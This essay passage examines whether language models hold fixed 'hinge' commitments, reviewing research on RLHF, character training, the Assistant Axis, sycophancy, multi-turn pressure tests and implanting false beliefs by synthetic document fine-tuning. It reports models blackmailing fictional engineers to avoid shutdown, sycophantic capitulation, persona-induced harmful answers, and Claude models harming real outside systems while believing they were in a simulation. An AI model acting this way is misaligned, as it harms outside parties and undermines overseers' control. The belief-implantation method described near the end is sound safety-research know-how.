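They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. In the recipe example, each antique line tripled the odds that the text came from an old cookbook. Here, a reward advantage of 1 raises a response's odds about as much as three or four antique lines. On this reading, post-training creates a disposition by reweighting what pretraining had already made possible, which fits the idea that post-training selects one character from many.

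But this evidence is unusual, because a rater's preference for modest answers indicates nothing about the subject of the question, whereas an old-fashioned line in a recipe does indicate that the recipe is old. The mathematics treats the model as if it had learned that its answer was good, where "good" means whatever the reward model scores highly. If the raters had preferred bluffing, the same calculation would have made the model bluff more, so the training explains the model's disposition without justifying it.

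The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments. The formula is probably better for predicting the direction of a change in disposition than its size.

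### Writing a character down

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is an unusually detailed attempt to specify a character in advance. Anthropic uses it directly in training, including for synthetic data and for ranking responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). It is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself, according to an article by Mor, Abend and colleagues, which the University of Oxford introduced in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

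According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to have "psychological security" and a sense of self, partly for Claude's own benefit and partly because they could affect its judgement and how safely it behaves. If an assistant had no settled account of what it was, a user might persuade it that its real self had different values and that it should act on them. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises concerns about a document that attributes a sense of self, discomfort and wellbeing to Claude, but such a description might steady a model's behaviour even if it were false as psychology.

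Anthropic also gives its reasons for the values, which seems to count against the view that the character doesn't derive from reasons. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the company as betting that a model trained to reason about values, as well as to follow guardrails, will be safer and more durable. If the character depends on these explanations, then it has grounds.

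Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether the explanations matter. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that shared five rules: be honest, avoid harm, favour America, prefer six listed cheeses and never cheat on an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived every rule except favouring America from American interests.

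All three versions taught the preferences, so the models almost always chose a listed cheese. When the researchers asked why, the models with assigned rules cited the constitution, and those with derived rules cited benefits to America. But the reasons they had learned to give made little difference to their honesty, misbehaviour or ability, or to how well the rules held up when later training worked against them.

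Other results point the other way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from tests in which models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to a summary by Khursheed and colleagues, that work found that teaching a model the values behind good behaviour can help it behave well in new situations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a similar result from Li and colleagues, whose models generalised better from explained values than from lists of rules. Models given only the rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse violations.

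The disagreement may come partly from the quality of the reasons. American interests are a strange basis for honesty, and an even stranger one for a taste in cheese. But even a good explanation can help without becoming the model's ground for acting. Suppose a developer teaches an assistant not to recommend doses of medicine, and explains that it can't examine the patient. The learner can infer from this which generalisation the developer intends. The explanation supports caution about recommending exercises for a possible fracture, which the rule alone doesn't cover, but not about discussing the history of aspirin. It would then work as better training data, much as reasons can help a child learn good manners even if the child later keeps only the manners.

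### Two recipes for character

Anthropic hasn't published its full method, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released one that anyone can run. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, malicious and humorous ones. One of the humorous character's statements is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

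A larger model then answered many prompts with these statements in its context, while the small model being trained answered without them. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

In the last stage, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the same character. The biography generated by an easy-going version of Meta's Llama gave its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training the model on these texts filled in details that the original statements had left out.

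To test how firmly the character was established, Maiya and colleagues began conversations with an ordinary answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A model that was only playing a part might return to the ordinary assistant's manner. A separate program predicted which of the 11 characters had written the second answer. Its average F1 scores, where 1 means it identified every character correctly, were as follows.

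| Model | After DPO only | After the self-written data too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The researchers also had each model choose between paired traits, drawn from about 150, without saying which it had chosen, and inferred its preferences from how it then behaved. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Models with different pretraining had converged on much the same preferences, as one would expect if character came mostly from post-training. All of this work used small models, with other models as judges.

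*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used an exactly defined trait, which was to value money by the formula u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. For an agent with this trait, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a sure $38, so it should choose a sure $40 over that gamble. But it should turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. The aim was a particular degree of caution, so an agent that refused every gamble would also be wrong.

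They described this agent in the first person and trained four models on 960 open-ended situations, such as charity grants and research budgets. The training included no menus of numerical gambles, but it made all four models more risk-averse on such menus, the two Gemma models much more than the two Qwen models. In every model, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than decision procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the wording.

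The larger Gemma model acquired a cautious disposition that resembled the conclusion of an argument, but it wasn't using the argument. When the researchers gave it gambles close to the break-even point, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

### A direction for the assistant

Some researchers have looked for the assistant's character inside the model. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They collected 1,200 answers per role from each model and averaged the activations for each role.

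The roles differed mainly along one dimension, which was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. They could then score any reply by how far it lies along that direction.

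The identity a model adopts depends partly on this score, which engineers can adjust. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba had developed it. After they changed the score by pushing its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The assistants' scores stayed high in conversations about coding or writing but fell when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the assistant about its own nature. In a separate conversation about AI consciousness, a user mentioned that relatives were worried about them, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

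The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis. This suggests that each message does much to bring out or suppress the character, which is a difficulty for the view that character is a fixed foundation. Ordinary how-to questions also brought Qwen back towards the assistant after a prompt had made it play a broker of inside information, and it then refused about half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

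The three models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time when prompts assigned them a harmful role, compared with at most 4.5% when the same questions came without the role. For Qwen and Llama, the researchers set a minimum score and, whenever a reply scored lower, adjusted the activations just enough to raise it to the minimum. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering results on tests of ability.

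Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's character. They tested no frontier models and none with reasoning training, so current products may keep to the character more reliably. They also measured drift using simulated users, who may not behave quite as people do. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't assume that it is the one true assistant direction.

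The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects drift with the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that developers never fully defined the assistant, so models fill the gaps with patterns from their training text.

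### Is character superficial?

If post-training mostly reweights what a model already has, it may add very little. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

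Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this vague claim measurable. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, not counting the pretrained model, which the program can use. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, raised one pretrained model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. None of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% without such help.

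Critics objected that scores keep rising as developers add more fine-tuning, which shouldn't happen if the ability were already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to specify a target score, because a modest score may take a few hundred bytes and an excellent one far more. For a smaller model, Olmo3 7B, they needed about 600 kilobytes to get their best mathematics results from the pretrained version. After post-training, anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. This evidence suggests that post-training gives easy access to good performance that pretraining had already made possible.

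*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only the last step of the calculation, which turns a model's internal state into probabilities for tokens. This was enough to make a model safe and inoffensive, but not to match a fully trained assistant on mathematics or factual questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this is a poor way of finding short programs, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that anything deep is missing. The safety result still bears directly on character, because refusing harmful requests is one of the dispositions that seem most like a settled commitment.

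A change that takes little information to specify can have a large effect. Picking one character out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, but a director who tells an actor to play Iago instead of Othello changes everything the actor says. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, the material for an assistant's character comes from pretraining, but post-training could still decide which character answers the user.

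### Trained to give way

Post-training can also make a model less steady by encouraging sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

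Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the reward formula to explain why training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards than corrections. Suppose agreeing with the pupil's 54 has a reward advantage of 1, and beta is again 0.25. If the pretrained model would have agreed 10% of the time, the trained one agrees 86% of the time. If it would have agreed one time in a thousand, the figure rises only to about 5%. So if pretraining has made the model confident enough in the right answer, a bad reward can have almost no effect.

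But not all sycophancy comes from rewards. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken before and after various stages of post-training. They asked the models multiple-choice questions and measured how a wrong suggestion changed the probabilities of the answers.

When the suggestion came before the question, even the pretrained models gave it some weight, and they gave it more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training barely changed this ranking of sources. It also made the models much firmer in their answers. The typical lead of their preferred answer over the next one grew by a factor of two to twenty, while their accuracy improved far less.

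The results were different in conversation. After the model answered correctly, the user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Naming a wrong alternative was even more effective. The post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Every post-trained version of OLMo-2 gave up all its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter, so post-training doesn't inevitably cause this weakness. The models had seven to eight billion weights and answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may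 do better.

In one model family, Tülu 3, the habit of deferring was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and DPO then reduced it. Example conversations can evidently teach deference too. Developers often use pairs of existing models to generate preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the new model became, even when the data were neutral. A developer can therefore pass on sycophancy without intending to or seeing it in the examples.

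Sycophancy counts against the idea that post-training inherently makes an assistant steady. The same methods can teach a model to keep its position under pressure or to abandon it, and a single model can learn to do both. It might refuse to discuss nerve agents but agree that seven times eight is 54 when a user insists.

### What depends on character

Character has some features of animal faith. It shows in what an assistant does even when no one raises the subject, and it seems largely ungrounded, since the same training steps can instil a malicious character or a loving one. Whether a disposition persists when challenged depends on which disposition it is and how the developer trained it.

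Much of a model's reasoning doesn't presuppose its character, which is a difficulty for this view. A sarcastic tutor and a gentle one can do the same sum, just as people with different temperaments can share a belief in the future. Maiya and colleagues gave their models five standard tests before and after character training. The loving and principled characters mostly scored about as well as the original models. The malicious one did worse, especially on factual questions, but its training had included subtly wrong answers.

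Trust in the user is the main exception. If a user says their flight lands at nine, the assistant plans around that time without asking for proof, and every later step depends on it. Wittgenstein's child trusts its informants in much the same way, long before it learns that some are unreliable. But post-training doesn't fully explain this trust, because Yao and colleagues found some of it in models that had only been pretrained.

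## The view that nothing in a model plays this role

An assistant that plans around whatever arrival time its user gives may also go along with a user who insists that the earth is flat. If a persistent user can talk a model out of anything, perhaps none of the three candidates plays the role of animal faith, because no commitment stays fixed while the rest of the model's reasoning changes. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without testing any models, because they think such commitments belong to living creatures who share a way of life and a language model is not the kind of thing that can have them.

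### Sixteen models and five plain facts

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for claims that a model won't give up within a single conversation. They count a model as believing something if it consistently asserts it, gives relevant reasons for it and draws the right inferences from it. They chose five falsehoods that any model ought to reject: that 2 + 2 = 5, that the earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Apollo moon landing was fake, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

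They first tested eight models available in October 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation opened with one of the falsehoods, which the models usually rejected strongly. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, adapting each step to the model's replies.

Some of the researchers' arguments were personal and made agreement a test of friendship or trust. Others questioned whether a program trained on text can know anything. The researchers also used the model's small admissions to demand larger ones, and criticised how it was arguing instead of answering what it said. Their aim throughout was to get the model to accept something inconsistent with its original claim.

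Conversations lasted up to 14 turns in the first round and up to 20 in the second. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run, either by endorsing the falsehood or by openly suspending judgement, for example by putting the chances at 50-50. Discussing the falsehood only as a hypothesis didn't count.

All eight older models abandoned correct answers, usually within three to eight turns, and personal pressure was enough to make each of them do so. They changed their answers most readily on the capital of Spain and took longest to change them on arithmetic. In the second round, the four flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) replied that trusting someone doesn't change the facts. They maintained this position when the researchers expressed frustration or threatened to end the conversation.

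General scepticism worked better on these models. The researchers argued that a model gets everything from data it can't check, and that it can't justify its own reasoning without using that reasoning. They concluded that it has no right to reject any particular claim, including the false one. Some models accepted the first steps and then the conclusion. Others gave in only after the researchers began criticising how they argued. The researchers eventually got every model to abandon or suspend a claim it had at first defended.

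### Argument all the way down

A pupil who sees an algebraic proof that 1 = 2 concludes that the proof contains a mistake. She may need ten minutes to find the line that divides by zero, but she never doubts in the meantime that 1 and 2 are different. G. E. Moore reasoned the same way about his hands, since he was surer that they existed than he was of any premise a sceptic could use to argue otherwise.

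Sokol and colleagues think that nothing in a language model plays the role of animal faith. In their view, newer models are better debaters but still treat 2 + 2 = 4 as people treat a contested opinion. A person with a core belief can reject an argument against it without finding the flaw. The models held out only while they had a good reply, so the researchers conclude that it is "argument all the way down", with no core belief supporting the arguments.

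The sceptical argument the researchers used is mostly sound. It closely resembles Hume's argument about the billiard balls, and it applies to people too, since they can't check their own reasoning without reasoning. The mistake is in the step from "I can't prove this without going in a circle" to "the chances are 50-50". If that step were valid, 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 6 would each have a 50% chance of being true, which adds up to 150%. But the researchers' point is that a shopkeeper can go on giving the right change without spotting this mistake.

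Some of the newer models did at first respond much as the researchers say a person would. Asked to take a small step towards a falsehood, Claude Opus 4.6 replied that 2 + 2 = 4 and that this wasn't changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation. The researchers suspect that this stubbornness comes from guardrails, meaning training not to give way on well-known facts, though they acknowledge that they can't confirm this from behaviour alone. They also say that only a change in pretraining would show genuine persistence. It isn't obvious why the source should matter, since children also become certain of sums by being drilled in them, and we don't usually think less of their certainty for that reason.

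### What giving way shows

The study compares models with people throughout, but it tested no people and takes its account of human stubbornness from earlier work in psychology and philosophy. A human comparison group would show how many adults could face twenty turns of hostile argument about what they can know without once saying that they weren't sure. After an hour on Descartes, a philosophy student may well admit that he can't be certain there is a table in front of him, and then put his coffee down on it. The study would count him as having given way, because it treats suspending judgement as equivalent to reversing it.

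That definition matters here because Hume's sceptic gives way in the same sense and still keeps his beliefs. A model that called the sum uncertain and then added up a bill correctly would be doing what he does, but the study would count a failure as soon as it called the sum uncertain. The study measured giving way by what the models said about the disputed claim, so it doesn't show what they would have done with the claim in another task.

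Some models may also have been playing along. One DeepSeek model agreed to adopt the user's perspective on 2 + 2 = 5, but added that its replies would be commitments within the dialogue and not claims about the world. The researchers counted this as giving way. After GPT-4o accepted that the earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp in a vast room. The researchers take this as a sign that the change had spread to the model's inferences, as a change of belief would. But a novelist who had agreed to write about a flat earth would write much the same description without believing it.

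The any-run rule also makes failure look more general than it may be. Suppose a model gives way in one conversation in ten, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it gives way at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, in five runs on one claim, and 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, in five runs on each of five claims. The researchers defend the rule by saying that a user has one conversation, not an average of several, and that the rule isn't meant to estimate a rate. They also set the models to pick the most probable token every time, which makes repeated runs more alike, so five runs may provide little more information than one.

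It is also doubtful that all five claims are hinges. Someone who had always thought that Barcelona was the capital of Spain could learn otherwise and still trust maps, memory and arithmetic. The claims about the sum and about the shape of the earth are better choices, since Wittgenstein used similar examples. He also treated it as certain that nobody had been to the moon, which is no longer true.

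Throughout these conversations, the models still took the user's words in their ordinary senses, treated their own earlier replies as things they had said, and, above all, assumed that a contradiction has to be resolved. The researchers say that the models put coherence ahead of established facts. If so, a demand for consistency served as a hinge, and the user could get the models to abandon the accepted shape of the earth only because that demand stayed fixed. This suggests that the models had the wrong hinges for the occasion rather than none.

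### Two versions of the results

In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues report that three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, resisted on all five subjects. GPT-5.2 didn't give way in any of 65 turns (13 per claim), while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. The revised paper still includes these notes, but according to its main text, the flagship models also gave way in the end.

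Most likely, the 65 turns came from a shorter sequence, and the models failed only when the researchers extended the conversations and added more philosophical pressure. In that case, both accounts are true, but of different tests. The accounts of Gemini 3 Pro are harder to reconcile. According to the main text, it resisted personal pressure entirely, but the supplement quotes it declaring that evolution is false after the user complained that its refusal was hurting their partnership.

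At the next demand, Gemini 3 Pro withdrew the statement and said that overwhelming evidence supported evolution. GPT-5-mini recovered in a similar way on several subjects. These recoveries are evidence that the models had not permanently abandoned the claims, and a conversation that stops as soon as the model gives in can't show them.

The supplement also describes an argument about the moon landing, before which the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality. After long pressure, the model said that it had no justified degree of confidence that the landing had happened, and that if it had to give a number, it would say 50% to represent withholding judgement. The researchers infer that its usual firmness is a rhetorical tool that a change of persona can switch off. The result comes from one model on one subject, and it also fits the view that character plays the role of animal faith.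 If a model's firmness comes from the character that post-training gives it, then changing that character should change how firm it is.

### Tests on later models

Several groups have since tested newer models, but mostly for sycophancy rather than resistance to philosophical scepticism. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. Under an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the models were often sycophantic. Telling them to put accuracy first made all of them less so, but it also encouraged a paternalistic manner. A single instruction can therefore make a model firmer, much as a friendly persona made GPT-5.2 less firm.

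*SPINE* (2026) applied pressure for longer and found that every model it tested gave in more often as the number of turns rose. The models that resisted best were also the most likely to recover after a mild lapse. Models were generally firmer about unethical requests than about false assumptions built into a question, so they may hold to their refusals more reliably than to facts. *SPINE* includes cases where the model was already wrong in its first reply, but the share of these cases is fixed from the start and so can't explain the rise.

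*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges, which offer no new information, led models to drop correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. If the challenges had made the models check their work, the models should have fixed some wrong answers too. This is a problem for the phrase "argument all the way down", because the models changed their answers without being given an argument.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) adds a complication. It studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, under generic social pressure such as doubt or an appeal to what everyone thinks. The models gave up correct answers, but the paper reports that the working can stay correct while the final answer changes. A model that works out the right answer and then tells the user something else hasn't lost its commitment in the way that the final answer suggests. It may be agreeing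 only to end the pressure.

### Living creatures and shared practices

The philosophical case for this view would hold even if a future model won every argument. If a hinge is an animal certainty that consists in acting, as Moyal-Sharrock holds, then something that never physically acts has no hinges, even if it always names the capital of Spain correctly. Santayana's account also relies on a creature that its mistakes can harm, such as an animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff. Nothing happens to a model when it puts a staircase in the wrong place in a story.

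Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, makes a more cautious argument about how the word "belief" is used, without claiming to have discovered that models lack some inner ingredient. Following the later Wittgenstein, he asks where the word is ordinarily used, and answers that we use it for active creatures who find things out and then change what they do. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back, but a program that only exchanges text with a user can't do this, even if it talks about pots well.

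Shanahan describes a series of systems to which the word "belief" can be applied with less and less caution. He starts with the bare function that gives probabilities for the next token, which he thinks is too passive to have beliefs. A chatbot built on that function at least does something, so it is natural to say loosely that it thinks a certain person wrote a certain paper. He then moves to systems that also take in images, then to those that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally to those that control a robot or a body in a virtual world.

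Shanahan's argument therefore gives uncertain support to the view that nothing in a model plays this role. Many language models now work as agents that can open files, run programs and respond to the results. An agent that looks in a folder for a report, finds none and writes one is doing something quite like looking into the pot. Although it has no eyes or legs, it finds something out and acts on it.

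Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, sets a requirement that no such improvement can meet. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means undertaking a commitment that others keep track of. If a surveyor says that a bridge is safe, others can ask for her reasons, challenge them, and hold her responsible if it falls down. Fenoglio argues that when a language model produces the same sentence, people still do all the checking and bear all the responsibility. The model undertakes no commitments, so it has none to keep or abandon.

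For Fenoglio, this depends on position, not ability. Behaviour can't show that a system occupies such a position, just as playing excellent tennis doesn't make someone a member of the club. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position, but he denies that models will acquire it simply by becoming more capable.

He is probably right about responsibility, since nobody can fine a language model. But the requirement is too strict for an account of animal faith, because it excludes animals. Hume's greyhound waits where it expects the hare to turn, though it doesn't give or ask for reasons and no one holds it to any assertion. Wittgenstein's squirrel gathers its stores without taking part in any practice of mutual assessment. A body and a shared practice are separate requirements, and these animals meet only the first. If "commitment" has to imply accountability,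 then a dog has no commitments either, and we can ask the question about models again using a different word.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, such as guiding inference and action, not because of what it is made of. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models meet the conditions that philosophers have proposed for beliefs and desires. They divide this into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

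Their main example for the first part is an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played well in games that opened with a move absent from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised the lists.

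Other researchers suspect that this model chooses its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Even so, it evidently tracked a board that no one had mentioned and relied on it for every move. In this small way it resembles Hume, who supposed, when a porter arrived, that there was a staircase he couldn't see.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think a lack of senses rules out representing the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model, so there is a causal chain, though a long one, from cats to the model's internal states. They also point out that many current models take in images. An argument that depends on models having only text is therefore fragile, because engineers can add other kinds of input without changing the basic design.

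They also have a partial answer about stakes. Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help an animal survive, so a model's internal states can have the function of tracking the world. A person who has never been bitten by a snake may still flinch at one, having inherited the reflex from ancestors for whom snakes mattered. Penalties for errors in training might similarly have shaped a model's expectations, even if errors have no consequences for the model now. This makes the absence of present danger less decisive, though an animal has both inherited reflexes and present dangers to avoid.

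Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. They see no reason why a person who lived entirely through text should lack beliefs, and they find coding agents striking because these make plans, test the results and revise the plans when they fail. But a user sets the agent's goals, each session usually starts without memories of the last, and several layers of training and instruction pull the agent's behaviour in different directions. They call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

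They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. This might explain why a model says different things in different conversations, but not why it defends the shape of the earth on turn one and abandons it on turn eight of the same conversation. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, and that models sometimes say things they don't believe. This fits fairly well with the older models giving in to appeals to friendship, and with the split between a model's working and its answer. It fits less well with GPT-5.2, which held its position through a great deal of displeasure before the sceptical argument changed its answer.

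### A premise that evidence didn't move

Models that yielded too little complicate the debate about models that yield. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its security testing. Claude models were told that they had no internet access and were taking part in an exercise, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they took harmful actions against real outside systems. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have done this because they believed their surroundings were simulated. It now says that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

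One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time. It took realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation.

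This premise looks very much like a hinge. It stayed fixed and determined what could count as evidence, as the age of the earth does for Wittgenstein's geologist. Yet the model's actions depended on it less than its words suggested. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added signs that the surroundings were real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its surroundings might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with its plan in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

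Weakening a commitment that other reasoning presupposes should make a difference, but here it made little. Momentum may explain more. When Anthropic added a reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity followed. This resembles Hume's galley, which glides on after the rowers stop.

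A second, unreleased model is a better example of behaviour that depended on a premise. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy. Late in the incident, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed this part with different sentences inserted into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence described its surroundings as real, in 14% when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it described them as simulated.

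Neither case is quite animal faith. The models' instructions supported the premise, and evidence against it was available, so holding on to it was more like ignoring an X-ray than living with Hume's problem. But the second model did hold a premise fixed and use it to interpret what it found and decide how to act. It could hardly have done this if it treated every claim as open to revision. The premise came from the prompt, though, and the model's weights would not have carried it into the next conversation.

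## How firmly models hold beliefs that were implanted in them

Researchers can also train a false premise into a model's weights, so that it persists across conversations. This is useful because some safety tests work only if the model believes something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it. The same experiments help to explain what makes a belief stable. A model's ordinary knowledge came from pretraining, is mostly plausible and fits with the rest of what it learned, so it's hard to tell which of these properties makes it stable, but researchers can vary them in an implanted belief.

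How firmly a model holds an implanted belief depends heavily on how plausible the belief is. It probably also depends on how well the belief fits the model's other beliefs, though this is hard to separate from plausibility. It also matters whether the belief is in the weights or only in the prompt. Whether the model acquired the belief in pretraining or later seems to matter less than one might expect.

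### Forty thousand documents about cake

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One of the false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C).

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description includes background and consequences so that the documents won't contradict one another. For a false law of gravity, for example, it might specify whether a year is still the same length.

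A language model then lists kinds of documents that could mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them in full, and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, for around $80.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Without the web pages, the model tends to bring up its new belief in unrelated conversations. A short label at the top of each synthetic document also helps prevent this, because the model learns to associate the documents' focus on oven temperatures with the label.

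The researchers also tried synthetic chats, which worked about as well as documents when the model learned from both sides of the conversation. In one chat, a user asks for reading on cake baking for apprentice chefs. The assistant says that 450°F is the professional standard and creates a perfect dark crust, then recommends a real textbook. A model trained on such texts picks up the temperature along with advice about something else, much as Wittgenstein's child picks up the existence of the mountain.

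Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less compute. One was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. The other, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It searches for a layer that stores the existing fact and alters that layer so that the phrase "optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

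They sorted the false facts into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
| Events before the training data end | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
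| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The egregious group includes the cake temperature and the claims that sums like 2 + 2 have different answers in different places and that some honeybees break the sound barrier. The most recent events are a weak test, because the model had nothing to unlearn. The researchers had also reversed news stories about surprising events, so the false version often seemed more likely from the start.

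### From the oven to the repair bill

The researchers measured what they call belief depth, which covers how far an implanted belief generalises, how well it withstands challenge, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles its representations of ordinary knowledge.

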